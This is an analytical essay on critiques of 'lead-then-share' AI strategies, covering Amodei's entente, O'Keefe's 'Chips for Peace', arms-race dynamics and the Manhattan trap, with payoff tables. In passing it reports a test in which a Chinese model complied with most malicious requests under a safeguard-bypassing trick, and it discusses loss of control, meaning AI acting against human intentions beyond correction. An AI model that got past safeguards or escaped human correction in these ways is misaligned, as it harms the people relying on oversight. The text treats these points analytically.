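# The criticism that lead-then-share AI strategies fuel arms races and disguise hegemony

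## What lead-then-share strategies propose

A lead-then-share strategy is a plan in which one state or coalition first gains an advantage in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and then offers other countries its benefits, usually on conditions. In the versions that Western executives and analysts have proposed since 2024, the coalition consists of democracies and is led in practice by the United States, because the companies with the most capable models are American. The best-known version is the "entente strategy" of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Supporters think such a strategy is the safest way for democracies to get through the arrival of very powerful AI. Critics think it will start an arms race and that the promise to share disguises domination.

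### Why a lead, and why chips

The strategy rests on the expectation that AI will reach superintelligence, meaning that it will far exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have kept improving as developers train them with more computing power. *The AI guys meet national security* quotes a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects systems "vastly smarter than humans". Amodei's phrase is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

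If Aschenbrenner or Amodei is right, a lead in AI is worth more than a lead in other military technology. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the balance of power will survive if a state falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles. But whoever leads on superintelligence, he argues, will have a "decisive military advantage", meaning a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

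Proponents think democracies can get such a lead, or at least a useful one, because of where chips come from. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) estimated in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print their finest circuits. A country that cannot buy from these firms has to build substitutes, as China is trying to do.

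Export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or related technology abroad, turn that position into leverage. Governments can adjust them finely. Shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published an "AI diffusion rule" that sorted every country into one of three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under American arms embargoes faced the heaviest, and the rest of the world fell in between. The rule also covered the storage of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but by a week before then the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule in favour of something simpler.

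### The steps

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), gave the whole sequence in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The democracies secure their hold on the supply chain for advanced chips.
2. They block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
3. They scale up their own AI quickly and gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", part of which they convert into military superiority.
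4. They offer the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries, in exchange for support.
5. As the coalition grows, its remaining adversaries become more isolated, until they too are better off taking the bargain than competing.

The strategy depends on its last step, in which other governments decide whether to join the coalition. Suppose a government expects benefits B from membership, would have to give up C to meet the coalition's terms, and expects O if it stays out. It joins when B − C is greater than O. The coalition can raise B by sharing more generously. It can lower O by withholding chips, building a military the outsider cannot match, and recruiting the outsider's allies. Amodei proposes doing both, and calls them the carrot and the stick. The lead matters to both because without it the coalition has little to offer that a country could not get elsewhere, and little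 to withhold.

### From "Chips for Peace" to the entente

Both 2024 proposals invoke "Atoms for Peace", the speech in which President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that the United States would promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting the danger of nuclear weapons. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, modeled his plan's title and much of its structure on it. Under the plan, published in July 2024, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and coordinating to stop non-members from undercutting those first two commitments.

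The commitments reinforce each other. Benefit-sharing compensates states for the burden of accepting safety rules. Non-members with lax rules could still endanger everyone, so members use export controls to deny them high-risk systems. O'Keefe compared the early form of this arrangement to COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export limits during the Cold War. A central organisation would set standards, and inspectors and fellow members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

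O'Keefe made the most specific sharing proposal in this line of thought. The states that gain most from AI would be obliged to contribute, and recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own institutions, and cash. He wanted the likely recipients, especially in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), to be "in the driver's seat" when members draft these commitments. He conceded that some there understandably feel that similar earlier programmes, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, fell short of their promises.

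He also saw that under any such plan, a recipient might take the shared chips and model weights and then leave. The plan therefore has to strengthen recipients and still work if one defects. This risk favours sharing what the coalition can later withdraw, such as access to a model running in someone else's data centre, over what it can't take back, such as a copy of the weights. O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join. He wrote that the scheme would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and did not join.

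Amodei's essay, three months later, aimed to help democracies prevail, whereas O'Keefe wanted to prevent catastrophes and offered shared benefits to win acceptance of the rules. Amodei saw "no strong reason" to think that AI would favour democracy and peace on its own, and feared that it would improve autocrats' tools of propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to be strong enough to set the terms for powerful AI's introduction. Other countries would receive AI's benefits in return for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. If all went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved, with democracies holding the upper hand permanently. Amodei called this very difficult to achieve. He credited the name "entente strategy" to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation.

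Elsewhere in the same essay he describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of AI-accelerated technologies such as new medicines. He presents this as something people would have to work for, not as a prediction, but it gives a sense of how large the benefits might be and why a government might put up with a good deal to get them.

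Anders Corr (2025), an admirer of Amodei, is clearer than Amodei about what a rival would have to do for its share. In Corr's *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Beijing would receive AI-enhanced civilian goods and services only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens would press for reform themselves. Corr believed that Amodei was the first to publish the idea of offering AI's benefits in exchange for peace. O'Keefe had already included benefit-sharing in a plan of this kind, though in exchange for safety rules.

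The physicist Max Tegmark reported in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others in the same circles privately call the "entente" strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". A critic in *Current Affairs* wrote that Amodei portrays a "shockingly simplistic" world of good democracies and bad autocracies.

### The coalition of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei developed his 2024 sketch into a programme. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that it could find and exploit software weaknesses on a scale that alarmed governments, and Amodei took this as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategy. He wrote that democracies should form a global coalition to build AI according to their common values, and should draw in the rest of the world by making membership increasingly attractive and staying outside "less and less attractive".

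Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate trade and regulation so that AI's economic gains spread faster inside the coalition. For instance, they would harmonise the approval of medicines to get drugs developed with AI through testing sooner. They would defend each other, produce drones and cyberdefences jointly, and share intelligence. They would also help each other through any employment crisis that AI causes, on the reasoning that such crises cross borders.

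The firmer of the two conditions for membership is that countries reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards similar to those Amodei recommends for the United States. These include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, oversight of such weapons by courts and legislatures, and an end to governments buying citizens' data in bulk from companies and analysing it. American law still allowed these purchases when he wrote, so the United States, which would lead the coalition, did not yet fully meet this standard. Members would also coordinate their safety rules. For the United States, he wants compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control (AI acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct), and automated research that could speed up the other three.

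Membership would start with like-minded democracies and extend to countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that still chose repression.

Amodei, who by the autumn was also calling for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is much more specific about chip export controls than about sharing. He names two bills before Congress that he would like passed, while he says that coordinated deployment "could help" bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. He proposes no fund or timetable for sharing and does not say who would decide whether a country had met the standards, whereas O'Keefe assigned responsibility for these tasks.

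### Two policies that people confuse with it

One strategy is to race for dominance without promising to share. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program". This was the first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The program, modelled on the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, would aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The program would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear government contracts and put its supplies in the top priority class for defence orders. Axios (2025) saw "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" behind such ideas.

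The recommendation contains nothing about what other countries would receive. In their introduction, the commissioners call for an American-led coalition of like-minded states, but its task is to align trade and investment policy against China. Their AGI programme is a version of the third of the five steps. The first two steps can also stand alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies. A lead-then-share coalition may begin with the same restrictions, but its members want to admit more countries.

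The other policy, exporting American AI to win the world market, comes much closer. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) commits the Trump administration to selling the whole "stack", from chips and models to finished applications and technical standards, to any country that will join "America's AI alliance". Groups of companies assemble packages, and federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, help arrange the deals. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, issued the same day, states that the purpose is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. The administration's *AI Action Plan* website refers more bluntly to a race for "global dominance". *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), by supporters of the policy at the Foundation for American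 Innovation, calls for the United States to become the world's "default supplier" before China can offer a credible alternative.

Under the administration's scheme, other countries get American AI by buying it, and the seller gains market share, although the administration prefers to talk of adoption and alliance. Amodei explicitly rejects the outlook behind the scheme, which treats AI as an instrument of trade policy. He thinks AI is closer to nuclear weapons. He asks partner countries for coordinated safety rules and limits on repression, while the administration asks buyers to meet American security requirements and complains of "burdensome regulations" in international bodies.

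In practice the two offers overlap, and a government in Nairobi or Jakarta might find it hard to tell them apart. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also backs the export drive, and both camps want allies to match American export controls. The U.S. federal government is prepared to impose tariffs on allies that sell adversaries what American firms may not.

### The dispute in outline

Critics from arms control argue that openly seeking the lead gives rivals a strong reason to race, and so starts the contest it is meant to win. Safety researchers fear that a race between nations will leave less time to make AI controllable and make its developers less cautious. Realists and critical theorists of international politics see these strategies as hegemony, meaning dominance based partly on force and wealth and partly on others' acceptance of the leader's rules. They add that outsiders cannot check whether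 the leader means well. Critics from the Global South object that sharing on the leader's terms repeats the dependence they know from colonial rule and conditional aid. The main defence, which Anthropic makes at length, is that somebody will lead in AI, and that an authoritarian state in the lead would be more dangerous than a coalition of democracies, whatever the coalition's faults.

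## The case for a democratic lead: authoritarian AI dominance as the greater danger

Because the main defence of lead-then-share strategies is a comparison, its holders do not have to show that a Western-led AI order would be fair, or even very safe. They make this comparative-risk reply piecemeal, in essays, speeches and testimony. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, probably within a few years. (Factual)
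2. The only realistic leaders are the United States with its allies, or China. (Factual)
3. AI frees rulers from their need for human enforcers, so an authoritarian state that has it could make repression permanent. (Factual)
4. A democratic leader is easier to correct when it goes wrong, and likelier to share. (Factual)
5. Dominance that people can correct is less bad than repression they cannot escape. (Value judgement)
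6. A democratic lead is therefore the better outcome, even if it brings hegemony. (Conclusion)

Evidence can help assess the factual premises, though most of them are forecasts. Someone could accept them all and still reject the value judgement, refusing to live under a hegemon.

### Somebody will build it

After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic thought Amodei's "country of geniuses" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei was a little less sure, putting his confidence in a similar forecast at 70 or 80 per cent.

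In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that building AI simply takes the right combination of data and computing power, so if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce a promise from them to stop. He thought the democracies could slow down slightly if they first denied their rivals chips. By the autumn he was calling more directly for slower development.

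Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by contrasting it with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals then because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. With superintelligence, he argued, a few months of secret work might give one side a decisive advantage, and both sides would know it.

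In an early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei pointed out that American companies don't face this problem with one another because one law can bind them all. No authority stands above the United States and China, and he expected the two to race by default.

The second premise depends on which countries have leading AI laboratories. According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier models. Amodei worries less about other autocracies because none produces frontier models, though some host large data centres. Critics dispute whether China would race if the United States held back.

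### Rule without enforcers

Dictators need people to watch suspects, make arrests and, in a crisis, fire on crowds, and those people can refuse. Amodei thinks this limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that AI will remove the limit. A powerful enough system could make sense of all the world's electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and find pockets of disloyalty before they grow. Drones could follow every citizen. An AI companion that had known someone for years could shape all of that person's opinions. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds robot soldiers and police programmed to obey a single leader, who would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. He argues that superintelligence might make a dictatorship permanent, which no past dictatorship has been.

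Anthropic treats Xinjiang as an early case. Chinese security agencies there combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human enforcers could not manage alone. Anthropic adds that China's exports of such technology have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

Aschenbrenner applies the same premise to foreign rivals, using the 1991 Gulf War as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet the American-led coalition beat it in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. If superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage. He thinks such a lead would probably allow a country to disable a rival's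 nuclear weapons. Amodei is less certain about that, but considers the stakes too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. He also fears that the leader could become very hard to catch as each generation of AI helps design the next.

Amodei thinks a balance of power would not be good enough. Even if no state could conquer the others, the world might split into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each with a population that could not overthrow its rulers. He suspects that rulers who cannot be overthrown may be the default outcome inside China. A lead that only protected the democracies would not improve the situation of Chinese citizens, so Amodei also wants the coalition to contain autocracies and limit their abuses, which broadens the strategy's aims considerably.

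Democratic governments could also use AI to do without human enforcers. Of the four actors that worry him, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies, including his own, last. He warns that because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a democratic government might get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. He adds that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. The case for a democracy to lead therefore depends on the fourth premise, about correction and sharing.

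### Correction and sharing

Aschenbrenner's case for democracy in *The Free World Must Prevail* is more modest than the title suggests. He believes strongly in freedom and democracy, but says that his worry about dictators doesn't rest only on the belief that "our values are better". He does not know what the right values are, so he prefers a system in which people can experiment, compete and correct their errors. A dictator with superintelligence could impose one plan for humanity and keep it in place. Preferring to leave questions open is also a value judgement, but a sceptical outsider could accept it more easily than a claim that Western values are superior.

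Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the more familiar case to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). He said an American win would be an opportunity to build transparency, accountability, individual rights and due process into the infrastructure of the AI era. He warned that if the Chinese Communist Party won, its aim of total ideological control would shape how the world uses AI.

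The claim that a democratic leader would share depends partly on a distinction, also found in O'Keefe's plan, between handing over a model and renting out access to it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that anyone given a copy of a powerful model also gets its military uses, whereas a company that rents out access could let a Chinese laboratory develop cancer drugs or produce energy more efficiently and still block questions about hydrogen bombs. He said that a country that is ahead can be more "magnanimous", and that in the long run he wanted all the uses of AI to reach everyone, under some form of international governance that the United States would take the lead in setting up.

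Aschenbrenner is more specific about timing, and would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win the race. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous systems in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits. He thinks that China would agree because it would have no better option, and that the offer might avert a last-ditch attack on Western AI projects.

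Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions from using its models, wherever those companies operate. Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry. Renting time on these models to Chinese drug researchers would have to wait until the democracies felt secure in their lead.

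### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on 14 May 2026, is the fullest recent statement of the defence. It contrasts two worlds that American policy might produce within two years.

| | Commanding democratic lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Washington closes the gaps in chip controls and curbs the copying of American models | Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens controls |
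| Chinese models | 12 to 24 months behind, and falling further back | A few months behind |
| World market | American AI runs the global economy; Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Cheap, "good enough" Chinese AI spreads, especially in the Global South |
| Security | American and allied defenders shut Chinese hackers out of more systems | Chinese military hackers get into infrastructure in most countries |
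| Rules | Democracies set them and have leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In introducing the paper, Anthropic warns that China might even overtake America. In the paper's milder second scenario, Chinese models remain slightly worse than American ones, but China gains ground by adopting them faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. Anthropic still ranks model quality as the most important front in the competition, ahead of domestic adoption, sales abroad and political stability.

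Anthropic's confidence comes from computing power. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The comparison omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the gap between the countries may be wider. In another study Anthropic cites, the United States has roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions.

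Anthropic says the United States currently leads China by "at least several months", a smaller gap than Chinese laboratories' limited computing power would suggest. It attributes this partly to the laboratories' talent and partly to two workarounds. The first is smuggling American chips or using them remotely. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which American law doesn't prohibit because it covers chip sales but not remote access. The second workaround is distillation, in which a laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company, collects its model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them.

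If the United States and its allies shut both routes, Anthropic thinks they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then not match a 2028 American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030. The forecast depends heavily on how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress comes from the workarounds rather than from their own research.

Anthropic wants the United States to lead China partly for safety. In a close race, it argues, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. A lead would remove that objection. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe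 and still be 18 months ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had also imagined a six-month delay for safety, and thought that a lead of only two months would leave no margin. Whether those in the lead actually use it this way is disputed.

A country can get ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, for example with export controls. Amodei prefers to rely on export controls where possible, because the more a country accelerates, the less time it has to be careful.

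Anthropic also presents figures on Chinese safety practice. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The American government's testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures support the claim that it matters who leads, but they provide little evidence about whether a close race makes developers careless, since they don't compare the same laboratories under more and less pressure.

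Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and argues that they will go best while the United States has a large advantage. It says a commanding lead would let Washington offer Beijing incentives to cooperate on AI governance and trade, and would give it more influence over safety practice in China. Amodei had limited hopes for talks in 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that narrow cooperation might be possible on AI that acts against human interests, but that it would not change the competition between the two countries.

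Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both have money at stake. Anthropic sells models that compete with China's, and it recommends that Washington promote American AI abroad. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. However, Anthropic gave up business when it barred Chinese-owned customers.

### Hegemony accepted and hegemony denied

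Supporters of a democratic lead in AI disagree about whether "hegemony" is a fair name for it. Some openly seek dominance. Computer Weekly quotes President Trump's preamble to the *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which makes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* cites with approval his earlier executive order, which committed to enhancing America's AI dominance "in order to promote human flourishing". Chhabra presented his recommendations to the Senate as ways to extend "American dominance in AI".

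Aschenbrenner accepts dominance for the sake of safety. He wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons, and to back those norms with military power. But he expects that anyone who controls superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he can only hope that the American constitutional tradition will prevent this. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the U.S. Marine Corps University, also urges the "Free World" to win the race, while warning that the winner would still face existential risks.

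Amodei told ChinaTalk that the plan isn't to "crush our adversaries" and that he doubted this would even work. In his June 2026 programme, he promised coalition members full authority over their own affairs. Even so, Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, which admires his 2024 essay, interpreted it as envisaging the "long-term hegemony of Western democracies". Amodei had also told the Council on Foreign Relations that whoever establishes dominance in AI will have "military and economic dominance everywhere". His statements are compatible if he means that the coalition would be able to dominate others but would promise not to.

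The Trump administration, which speaks of AI dominance at home, appeals to sovereignty when it promotes American AI abroad. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, urged governments to adopt American technology. He said the United States wanted to lead without "imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in" (MLex, *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). "Real AI sovereignty", he said, means owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people (*US Unveils AI Sovereignty Push at India Summit, Targets Global Tech Leadership*). He also "totally" rejected global governance of AI (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). The United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the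 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) took as a sign that Washington may support cooperation if it is voluntary.

Defenders of a democratic lead who accept that it is hegemony can simply argue that Chinese dominance would be worse. If they deny that it is hegemony, they are also claiming that a government could refuse the American offer, or accept it and later leave, without suffering for it. This is harder for Amodei to argue because he wants staying outside the coalition to become steadily less attractive.

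## The arms-control objection: seeking a lead starts the race

Defenders of a democratic lead usually treat the race with China as a fact they must respond to. If the arms-control critics are right, a lead-then-share strategy helps cause the danger its supporters cite to justify it.

### How cautious states frighten each other

The objection is older than AI. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for situations in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. No higher authority protects states, and no state can be sure what another intends. A state that buys weapons only to defend itself looks much like one preparing to attack, so its neighbours arm as well, and they all spend more without becoming safer.

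Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that this can happen even if every state is content with the world as it is. He borrowed an example from Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and all eat well. But a hunter who suspects another will run off after a hare has good reason to chase a hare first.

As Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) explains, Jervis thought the severity of a security dilemma depended on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fortress worries neighbouring states very little because it can't be used to invade them, but tanks can be used to defend a border or to cross it. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell from a weapon whether its owner wants it for attack or defence.

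Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, contrasts two accounts of how conflicts escalate. In the spiral model, both states want only security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility, so threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, one state is an aggressor looking for an opening. Concessions persuade it that its opponent is weak, and only firmness keeps the peace. Supporters of the spiral model tend to cite the summer of 1914, while supporters of the deterrence model tend to cite the Munich agreement of 1938.

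A policy that works in one model can be disastrous in the other. Jervis concluded that the two camps disagree less about how states behave in general than about what a particular adversary wants. Much of the argument over AI is likewise about China's intentions. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to exploit any American hesitation, whereas the critics think Beijing is at least partly reacting to what Washington does.

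### Why AI may be a hard case

AI does badly on both of Jervis's tests. An engineer can use a model to find and repair a software flaw, and a spy can use the same model to find and exploit it. A data centre that trains a medical model looks the same from outside as one that trains a military model.

It is less clear that AI favours attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects analysts' reasons for thinking it does: AI might help to design biological weapons, track down submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

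Critics also argue that AI capabilities are very hard to measure. During the Cold War, each side could at least try to count the other's bombers and missiles. Tests of AI models are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. They would then be more likely to fight, because each would expect to win.

The advantage of being first may also be unusually large. If Aschenbrenner is right that even a short lead could be decisive, a state that waited to learn its rival's intentions might be unable to catch up.

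### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) present the most systematic version of the objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that anyone who holds them should fear a race.

They identify two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require overcoming nuclear deterrence. Without that advantage, states would have no urgent reason to build it first. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect a rival to race.

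Suppose the United States starts such a project. Rational, well-informed Chinese leaders would see that its success would put them permanently at America's mercy. Amodei's talk of an "eternal 1991" could only confirm this. A nuclear-armed rival might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project is finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would not risk all-out war in return. In a war game about AI development that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

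They consider three ways the United States might avoid this, and reject them all. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but a project that large would show up in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning that it didn't need to attack. But the race would then have to be close, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety.

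Espionage makes the leader's position worse. If China can steal the model's weights, it keeps up easily and the American effort is wasted, but security good enough to stop the theft gives China more reason to attack. This is a problem for the strategy that Anthropic and Aschenbrenner recommend, because a wide lead with strong protection leaves a rival with the fewest peaceful options.

The other two dangers come after the project succeeds. One is loss of control, which would be catastrophic with a system that could defeat any army. The other is damage to democracy. Whoever controlled a system stronger than China's armed forces could also overpower Congress, the courts and the American army. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, and that a race would add to the danger because officials would build the system quickly and in secret, without asking the public.

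Supporters of racing cannot easily dismiss the argument about democracy, since Amodei and Aschenbrenner have both admitted to a version of the worry. The argument about war is weaker. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that seems as harmless as a computing project. They expect many officials to regard superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. They think war becomes much more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly, or if a crisis breaks out over Taiwan and its chip factories.

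A supporter of a democratic lead can also avoid the trap by making a weaker claim about what the lead would bring. Katzke and Futerman do not object to the United States keeping a general technological advantage over China, which they say need not involve a race to superintelligence. A government that wanted only a modest lead, and expected it to bring bargaining power rather than dominance, would not threaten China's survival. But that government could no longer argue that whoever comes second in AI loses everything, and much of the case for hurrying depends on that argument.

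### How much trust restraint needs

Many people who accept that a race is dangerous still think it is unavoidable. They see it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better.

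| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does. China reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because the more confident the United States is that China will hold back, the more it expects to gain by racing.

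Katzke and Futerman think this misdescribes superintelligence. They value racing alone at 2 instead of 12 because, in their view, the winner of a race risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

| Trust dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. The United States now does best by holding back if China holds back, but still does best by racing if China races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

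Let p be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means p is greater than 1/9. On these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is even a 12 per cent chance that China will do the same.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work even if inspection were quite imperfect. They also think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general. Drawing on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, they argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't spread throughout the army and economy, so that inspections reveal few secrets. They accept that ordinary AI meets neither condition,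 but expect a superintelligence project to need its own enormous, conspicuous data centres. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, proposes that intelligence agencies watch energy use while outside auditors and mechanisms built into the chips check what the computers are doing.

That expectation looks doubtful if superintelligence comes from gradual improvements to commercial models. Inspectors would then have no separate project to inspect and would have to monitor the same laboratories that sell coding assistants. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

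The threshold of 1/9 is also fragile. It depends on a state that restrains alone being only slightly worse off than one that races, with a payoff of 0 rather than 1. Yet the whole argument rests on the loser facing a rival with a decisive advantage. If Washington regards that as a catastrophe and values it at −15, restraint pays only when p is greater than 2/3. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, restraint requires even more confidence. The United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build. Including the risks of war and of damage to democracy, which the example leaves out, would lower that figure, but nobody knows by how much.

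The same reasoning applies to the promise to share. If Beijing believed that a victorious coalition would share AI's benefits generously and leave China alone, falling behind would be less terrible, and Beijing would need less trust to restrain itself. Amodei's offer to share therefore makes restraint easier, though the military superiority he also proposes makes it harder.

### Whose payoffs count

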